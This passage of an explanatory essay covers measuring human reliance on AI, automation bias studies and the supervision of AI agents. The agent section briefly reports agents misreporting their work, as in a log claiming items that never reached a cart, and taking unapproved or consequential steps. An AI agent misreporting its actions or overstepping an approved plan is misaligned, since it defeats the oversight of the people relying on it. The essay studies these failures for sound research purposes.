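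The two women need different training. The selective handler doesn't know which files to override, and telling her to trust the assistant more or less wouldn't address that. Her colleague needs to stop accepting recommendations she disagrees with on handwritten files.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, from 2021, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on it. The participants did follow the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing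 that people could improve on the AI.

Ideal performance is hard to estimate when every case is a different text, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect assumes the ideal decision-maker knows the answer to each case. Some of the "discrimination loss" may therefore come from errors that no real person could have avoided. They report the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

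### The case for judging by outcomes

Someone who prefers outcome-based measures can reply that the strategy-graded standard is too lenient because it depends on the information the handler had, which she partly controls. If she never opens a letter, all disagreements look alike to her, and following the assistant becomes her best choice. The standard also depends on how much information the tester gives the ideal handler, and the formula doesn't determine which amount is fair. A tester who gives her only the file type will set the standard at 92, while one who lets her read the whole file might set it close to 97.

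How much the handler could learn depends partly on what the assistant shows her. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. For example, anyone can check an AI's solution to a maze in seconds if it highlights a path to the exit, but not if it lists the factors behind its answer. In eight of the 29 tasks they list from earlier studies, people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. In three of those eight, people who saw the AI's answers without explanations did too. The other five were the ones where the explanation made the answer checkable. An assistant that quotes the exclusion clause beside its recommendation would let the handler check it in the same way.

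A stronger reply is that the assistant may change. Suppose an update makes it right on only 60 claims in 100, and both women carry on as before. The colleague who always follows it now gets 60 right, fewer than she would get alone. The selective handler, if she still accepts 74% of the good advice and rejects 71% of the bad, gets about 75, which is more than she or the assistant would get alone. Her two measures showed an ability that brought no extra correct answers while the assistant was excellent. Her colleague's relative self-reliance of 0 showed a risk that could not be seen in the total of 90.

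That is a good reason to report both measures, but they are still not a sound standard for individual decisions. Testing the colleague on more claims wouldn't help, because if the errors are indistinguishable, the best possible strategy scores 0 on relative self-reliance however long the test is. An insurer should also compare each handler's total with what she would have got by always following the assistant. Otherwise it might train the colleague to be more "balanced" and get worse decisions.

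### Three ways of scoring the same behaviour

The 22 studies split between the three views of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis identified:

- Ten take the *traditional* view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the first answer.
- Ten take the *appropriateness* view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures.
- Two take the *dominance* view, which considers whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, and includes cases where they agreed.

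The selective handler's same decisions could look too trusting in one study and fairly balanced in another, depending on which view each study takes. On the traditional view, she followed 83 of the 90 right recommendations (92%) and rejected five of the ten wrong ones (50%). On the appropriateness view, her figures are 74% and 71%.

The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' own expertise. So the results are a weak guide to how a claims handler with ten years' experience would treat an assistant she uses every day.

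### Professionals who ignore good advice

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined experiments in which more than 300 medical staff diagnosed real cases in six settings, including knee scans, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. The participants gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's opinion, and then gave a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 28% of the time.

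Participants' most common mistake was ignoring good advice. They were roughly twice as likely to keep a wrong diagnosis after correct advice as to change it, but they seldom gave up a right one after bad advice. The pooled estimates in the paper's text and table differ somewhat, but both show the same pattern. The spinal X-rays were an exception, as participants were more willing to change their wrong diagnoses of them. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that researchers have worried too much about over-reliance.

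Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 0.28, which they class as poor, but that figure is easy to misread. The score is the number of good decisions divided by the number of all cases, including those where the person and the AI agree. Those cases count as good only if the person's confidence moves in the right direction, for example by rising after the AI confirms a correct diagnosis. The AI contradicted the participants in just 27% of cases, so most of the score depends on changes in confidence. The handler who resolved all 34 disagreements correctly would get only 0.34, classed as "fair", unless agreement also changed her confidence.

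Participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. Some of this may have been good judgement rather than stubbornness, because the AI was less accurate than the average participant in two of the six settings.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance in ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right, and kept their own right answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But in every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements where the AI was right and 13 where it was wrong. People reached the right answer in about 18 of these 34 disagreements, while siding with the AI every time would have given them the right answer in 21.

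Berger and colleagues propose having one person and the AI judge each case independently. If they differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer makes the decision instead of the first. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

Tie-breaking wouldn't help much in the claims office. If the second handler is also right 70% of the time and her errors are independent, the three of them would get about 87 of 100 claims right, still fewer than the assistant's 90. Tie-breaking works best when the people are good at the task.

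### The same accuracy, but different errors

How people rely on an AI also depends on how its errors are distributed. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI models. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease. They had trained the other on data with far too many dengue cases (*class imbalance*), so it suggested dengue much too often. They chose the test cases so that each model was right on exactly half.

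Participants had an average relative AI reliance of 0.55 and a relative self-reliance of 0.58 with the balanced model, compared with 0.12 and 0.75 with the unbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unbalanced model's bias towards dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

But they still followed some of the advice. A relative self-reliance of 0.75 means that when the advice was wrong, they gave up a right answer about 25% of the time, twice as often as they accepted a correction when the advice was right. They also chose dengue more often after seeing the unbalanced model's advice, and over time they chose it more often *before* seeing the advice. So even the first answer, which the standard experiment treats as the person's own judgement, can reflect the AI's errors.

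The study had only 46 participants, all laypeople. But the same people scored very differently with two models that were equally accurate on the test, so a reliance score describes a person working with a particular tool.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice can also affect how they rely on it. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the advice and people who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, answering first brought people closer to the appropriate reliance level, though it made them slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow. The handler normally sees the recommendation as soon as she opens a file, so her reliance may be better in a test that makes her answer first than it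 is at her desk.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a claim under an exclusion clause that doesn't apply. The claim should be refused anyway, because the policy had lapsed. The handler accepts the recommendation, and by every measure described so far, this is good reliance. But her letter to the claimant gives a false reason, and the same misreading of the clause could lead to a wrong refusal on another claim.

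Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended Schemmer and colleagues' measures to account for correct predictions with incorrect explanations. In the claims office, a tester could ask the handler for her reason for each decision and score the reason separately.

People seem to care about an AI's reasons as well as its conclusions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people, then showed them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that best fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite.

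When participants were asked which advisor they would consult, they chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31%, and the second, which gave "right" advice for "wrong" reasons, 29%. Their preference for the third weakened when they picked advisors for new tasks. They were also less willing to use any advisor as the AI's role grew. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act for them.

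"Right" here means that the advice fitted someone's values, since the dilemmas had no correct answer. Park and colleagues also measured which advisor people preferred, but not whether they followed the advice. Their results are therefore no evidence that the handler would notice the wrong clause, but they suggest that her willingness to consult an assistant is a poor predictor of what she would let it do alone.

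### Work with nothing to accept or reject

All these measures need a recommendation that a person can accept or reject, and much work with AI doesn't involve one. If the handler writes a reply to an appeal with the assistant, she may ask for an outline, rewrite half of it, and have the assistant shorten the result, so there is no single moment at which she relies on the assistant.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over. They record the screen, keyboard and mouse, and use a language model to divide the recording into steps. For each step that involved AI, the model estimates the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the person took n steps and would have needed m without AI, then

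Offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose the handler's reply took six steps, and she used the assistant for two of them. Without the assistant, the work in those two steps would have taken six, so the whole reply would have taken ten. Her score is (10 − 6) / 10, or 0.4.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offloading score on 40 freelance programmers, who had either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The score averaged 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .072).

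A high offloading score isn't necessarily bad. The programmers also answered ten questions about how their application worked, and those who had handed over more to AI tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −.145), but 11 programmers had a moderate or high offloading score and still understood their code well. Five of the 11 had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with the tool to make a plan. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that these people were learning from the AI, in which case relying on it heavily may have been appropriate.

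Without those 11 programmers, the correlation is −.44, and the researchers use the rest to propose a threshold for over-reliance. That threshold needs testing on new people because the researchers had removed the participants who didn't fit the pattern, which would make the correlation stronger even if the pattern were weak.

The score also treats all steps as equal, so handing over the layout of a letter counts as much as handing over the judgement about whether an exclusion clause applies, if each saves the same number of steps. Padmakumar and colleagues separately label what people ask the AI to do, such as planning or carrying out a task, and whether they reuse, adapt, question or reject its output. For the handler's reply, those labels would be more informative than the 0.4, because an insurer would want to know whether she rewrote the paragraph explaining the refusal or pasted it in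 unread.

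## Automation bias and how it differs from reasonable reliance

If the handler pastes in the paragraph without reading it and it gives the claimant a false reason, her manager may blame automation bias, because she let the assistant's work replace her own. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on incorrect output from the aid, as the handler did when she refused the shoulder claim because of the date in the summary. An *omission error* is missing something because the aid did not flag it. The handler would make one if the summary left out an earlier operation on the same shoulder and she paid the claim, when she would have noticed the operation by reading the hospital letters herself.

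### Other explanations for the same mistake

The manager may be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the handler doesn't know that a rotator cuff repair is a shoulder operation. If so, she would have paid the claim even after reading every letter, and she needs some medical training rather than a lesson about AI.

*Complacency* is monitoring a machine less closely than one should because one assumes it is working. It concerns where the user looks, while automation bias concerns what she decides. She can be complacent for months without making a mistake if the assistant happens to be right. She can also make a commission error without being complacent, by opening the surgeon's letter, seeing March 2024, and deciding that the surgeon's secretary must have mistyped the year. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, considers two competing explanations of commission errors, that people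 stop looking once they have a recommendation or that they see the conflicting information and discount it.

*Anchoring* is the pull of the first figure a person sees on her own estimate, even when that figure is irrelevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the usual way to measure how far advice moves someone:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

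If the handler expects a claimant to be off work for 10 weeks, the assistant estimates 20, and she settles on 15, the weight she gives its advice is 0.5. That shows influence, but not necessarily bias. If the assistant's estimate is about as good as hers and independent of it, averaging the two is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

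The mistake may also result from a policy that is good overall, such as accepting every recommendation, as her colleague does, or not opening small typed claims.

### What a test has to show

A tester can call someone's mistakes automation bias only after showing that the same person would have done better on those cases without the aid. Suppose two handlers, Clara and David, each decide 60 similar files: 20 with only the original documents, 20 with an added summary that is correct, and 20 with an added summary that is wrong about something decisive. The tester assigns the files at random.

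| | Originals only | Correct summary | Wrong summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 16 of 20 right | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| David | 8 of 20 right | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Clara makes about six fewer correct decisions with the wrong summaries than she does on the same files alone. David does just as badly on these files with or without the summaries. A tester who compared only the last two columns would find a gap of nine for both and report that they were equally biased.

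Researchers often compare only how accurate people are when the AI is right and when it isn't. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, a gap the paper describes as characteristic of automation bias. The gap may reflect automation bias, but the AI could also have failed on the children who were hardest to diagnose, and clinicians would have done worse on those children even without the AI.

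Even the comparison with unaided work isn't enough by itself to show bias, because the colleague who accepts everything would also have done better alone on the seven claims where she was right and the assistant was wrong. It is fair to call her reliance bias only if she could also have known better with reasonable effort, for instance because the claim was large and she could have found the letter with the right date in a minute.

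If automation bias is specific to automation, we would expect people to defer more to a machine than to a person giving the same advice. In some breast-screening programmes, a second reader sees the first reader's opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases in which AI gave the first opinion with cases in which a person did. After a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI, so these readers deferred more to their colleagues than to the machine.

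### The simulated flights

Researchers first studied these errors in aviation. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

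Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. These errors meet both conditions for being called a bias, because students without the aid did better on the same events and the correct information was on the screen the whole time.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, although the paper's abstract states that the unaided group outperformed the aided one. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. They showed automation bias but were still right to use the aid, and they would have done better still if they had also glanced at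 the gauges before acting.

On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A questionnaire about how reliable the handler thinks her assistant is could therefore miss the problem.

In a 2010 synthesis, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, since both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with watching the machine, as the joystick task did in the flights. They found both problems in experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, though some later results are more encouraging.

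### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

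| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. Also, nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the two parts of the 60-point drop among the inexperienced readers, which are the help they lost when the suggestion was wrong and the harm the wrong suggestion did them.

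*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, did include unaided readings. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read the mammograms alone. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored each one from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, which the team published in July 2026. Of the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% (ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

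These are omission errors, and a large loss for experienced readers. But the same readers did better on the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them with the AI and 21% without it. The tool displayed anything that scored 10 or more, and a low score on a mark may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, which had marked areas at scores of 10 and 35.

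Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. They may have looked at the right place but dismissed what they saw, as in Skitka's second explanation.

Some of the drop may also have been reasonable. An unmarked image is evidence against cancer, so even an ideal reader would become a little less suspicious of it. The size of that reasonable drop depends on how many cancers the AI misses, and in this set it missed 14 of 40. A reader who assumed that the AI missed fewer would look more biased than she was.

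### Physicians and flawed chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

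Physicians who were offered only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who were offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's cases came with flawed advice, so if the whole loss occurred in those cases, it was about 28 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who saw the flawed advice was probably larger still.

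The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make people immune to wrong advice. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because no group worked without AI recommendations. Correct advice may have raised the first group's scores well above what those physicians would have achieved alone, and the group given flawed advice might have scored about 73% without AI.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

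### Who is prone to it

People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries. Respondents were given national-security scenarios in which they could get advice from an algorithm. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew somewhat more, and levelled off among those who knew the most. An insurer that gives everyone a one-hour introduction to AI could therefore move some claims handlers from distrusting their AI assistant to trusting it too much.

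Researchers later compared some of these respondents with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias could work for military personnel, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Rosbach and colleagues measured the effects of experience, confidence and time pressure together. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate across the threshold. In another 29, the expert went from wrong to right.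 On average, though, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage with the AI.

The 7% is hard to interpret as a rate of automation bias. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate among cases where the AI could have done this harm must be higher. But some of the 7% may be due to chance, because people who make a rough visual estimate twice will sometimes fall on different sides of 25%. The researchers would have needed a second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

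The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts relied on the AI more when they had less time. Experts relied on it less if they had more years of practice or had felt more confident working alone, but more if they felt more confident while using it. Confidence is therefore a poor warning sign unless the tester knows whether it is confidence in working alone or in working with the AI.

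Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended on automation more when hurried and another in which they depended on it less. A hurried handler may accept the summary because she has no time to open the letters, or she may fall back on her own habits because she has no time to read the summary properly.

People can also rely on AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical-reasoning questions with AI advice. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others did, and answered fewer questions correctly as a result.

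### What helps

Telling people to be careful has done little. In the second study in her report, Skitka repeated the flights with 144 students and three kinds of training. Students given the usual training, which said they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, averaged 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told that they *must* check averaged 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. A third group, taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, averaged 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Working in pairs and adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction reduced neither kind of error.

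The result fits how the two errors differ. Someone who has learned about commission errors gets a cue to check whenever an instruction appears, but with an omission error no instruction appears, so there is no cue. An insurer that tells handlers to double-check the summary may therefore reduce wrong dates without reducing missing operations.

Holding people accountable doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias, either. In a 1998 experiment with airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on some of the pilots, and it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for that pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues they had expected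 but that were never there. The handler might likewise say, sincerely but wrongly, that the surgeon's letter confirmed the date.

Warnings can help in simpler settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants used a biased AI to help classify tissue samples for made-up diseases, and a warning about possible errors reduced the AI's influence on them. The participants had no medical knowledge to fall back on and no caseload to get through, so this is only modest evidence that warnings would help in an office.

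Changing the interface doesn't require anyone to remember a lesson. He et al. describe three designs by Buçinca et al. that make people think before they see or accept advice. One shows the AI's answer only on request, another has the person answer first, and a third makes the person wait. All three reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The claims assistant could hide its recommendation until the handler has entered a provisional decision. That would add time to every file and might make her too attached to her first answer.

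Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

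The light came from the average rating of three other language models, so it flagged specific advice as doubtful. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from a second opinion rather than from closer scrutiny by the physicians. The trial also combined the light with the benchmark figure, so we can't tell which of them helped. In the claims office, a green light on a bad summary could give the handler one more reason not to open the letter.

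Some remedies help one group and hurt another. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants took a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Afterward, they judged their own performance much more accurately. Those who had overestimated themselves also relied on the AI more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. But those who had underestimated themselves became significantly worse at deciding when to rely on the AI. The researchers suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought, then wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI.

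Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. An insurer should therefore test an intervention on its own claims handlers before requiring it.

### When people ignore a better adviser

Making staff more resistant to advice would be a mistake where they already resist it too much, as the medical staff studied by Cabitza and colleagues often did. An employer who thinks only about automation bias may make this mistake.

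*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases. Half the physicians used a language model and half had only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so most of its potential benefit didn't show up in the diagnoses of the physicians who used it.

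That gap doesn't necessarily mean that physicians rejected good advice. They had access to a model, not a finished recommendation for each case, so some may have asked it the wrong questions or none at all. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

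Following an AI's advice can also correct more errors than it causes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. They confirmed a diagnosis they had already got right in 4,327 cases and replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one in 477. Even if the AI had misled them in all of the other 460, which include every case where they were wrong both times, it would have corrected more diagnoses than it spoiled.

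Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. They were barely better than chance at telling from physicians' notes who had used it. This is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

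### Why susceptibility is not a fixed trait

These experiments give little support to the idea that a person has a certain amount of automation bias that a test could measure. The ten mammography readers were badly misled when the AI marked nothing but, on average, were not misled when it marked the wrong thing. The pathologists relied on the AI more under a time limit. Skitka's training changed one kind of error but not the other, and a coloured light raised physicians' scores although the physicians themselves had not changed.

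The insurer should therefore score omission and commission errors separately, and record with each score how many files the handler had, how long she had for them, and when the recommendation appeared. Suppose Clara loses six correct decisions out of 20 when she has a whole morning and ten when she has an hour. An average of eight would describe neither situation. If she usually works under time pressure similar to the one-hour test, the insurer should test her under that condition. If the lost decisions disappear when she has more time, a smaller caseload may help more than another training course.

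Even under one set of conditions, 20 files are too few to label a person. Clara was right on 80% of files working alone and 50% with a wrong summary, but the 95% margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 28 points. Her true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of her decisions. If 20 handlers took the same test and their true losses were similar, the insurer could estimate the department's average loss to within about six points. It could then test whether that loss shrinks when the assistant shows its recommendation later.

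## Supervising AI agents that carry out whole tasks

So far the assistant has only given the handler a summary and a recommendation, and nothing happened to the claimant until the handler acted on them. Suppose the insurer now lets the assistant read the file, work out what the claimant is owed, write the letter, pay the money and close the claim. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in steps it chooses itself, using other software.

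More steps give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each of six steps right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all six right on only about 89% of claims. Early errors also carry over into later steps. If a summary contains a wrong date, the handler can check that one sentence against the surgeon's letter. Once an agent has acted on the date, the amount, letter and payment it produces are wrong too, and consistent with one another.

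The person supervising an agent also sees less of the work, because she relies mostly on the agent's own report of it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. In one run, the agent's log listed three items as added to a pizza order, and the person supervising believed it, but the cart held only two. The team later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were barely more accurate, and the display made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

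Some actions are also hard to reverse. A developer can usually discard an agent's changes and start again, but a claims office may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Most research on supervising agents is about developers, so it may understate the risk in claims work.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, such as reporting an action the agent never took, departing from an approved plan, or taking a consequential step without asking. They then had 73 experienced users rate scenarios of these failures. The more serious a kind of failure seemed, the harder users expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −.61). These ratings are opinions about scenarios, only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and those who had experienced a failure themselves thought it less serious and easier to notice.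 Still, an insurer shouldn't rely on asking its staff what has gone wrong, because only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure before they read the scenarios.

### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

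- *A priori control* is setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- *Co-planning* is working out an approach with the agent, often by splitting the task into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* is watching the agent work and stepping in when it goes off course.
- *Post hoc review* is checking and correcting the result.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. One developer had found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

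Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and they used shortcuts to do it. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the changes for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything, but the shortcuts can miss errors when an agent departs from a sound plan or when tests are too weak to catch faulty code.

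Twelve of the 17 worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) instead watched 19 developers supervise agents on the developers' own projects. Their paper, *The Work Behind Delegation*, divides the work into seven stages, from planning to updating the standing instructions that agents will use next time. The team also analysed online discussions, in which developers described saving effort by planning more carefully and by having other agents do some of the supervising.

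### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows where people lose track of an error in a coding agent's work. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

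In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 cases with usable results:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
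| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more faults in other ways, for a total of 28 of 71. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The most common way to fail was to check something irrelevant, so a tester who only recorded whether people checked anything would have passed nearly everyone.

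People who rated themselves better at programming fixed more faults, but those with more experience of agents did not. People fixed 8% of the faults in one task and 75% in another, so the overall rate is a poor guide to other work.

### Indicators for the three abilities

A tester can look for the same three abilities when the assistant acts, but needs different evidence of them.

People's awareness of an AI assistant's limitations shows in the access they give it. A claims handler who knows that the assistant misreads handwriting might let it pay small typed claims by itself but require her approval for handwritten ones. The tester should count both the unnecessary permissions she grants and the necessary ones she refuses, because refusing every permission prevents the assistant's mistakes but also stops it from doing the job.

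Verification now includes noticing when new evidence means an approved plan no longer fits. Aviation researchers call failing to notice this *plan continuation error*, as Mittal and colleagues point out. Verification also includes distinguishing an agent's claim that it ran a check from evidence that it did. For example, "Bank account confirmed" is a claim that needs evidence, such as a dated reply from the claimant, sent from contact details already on file.

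When an agent carries out a whole task, deciding whether to rely on it means choosing whether to let it continue, send it back or stop it. The right choice depends on what the agent has already done. For example, if an agent processing a claim has used the wrong policy to calculate an amount but hasn't paid anything, the claims handler can send it back to the beginning. If it has already made a payment, starting again may pay the claimant twice.

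### A scored scenario

A claimant with a shoulder injury is owed €600 for each week off work, and the file supports ten weeks. The handler approves the assistant's plan to pay €2,400 for the first four weeks and €3,600 for the other six a little later. She then has four decisions to make, each worth a point:

| What happens | What earns the point | What loses it |
|---|---|---|
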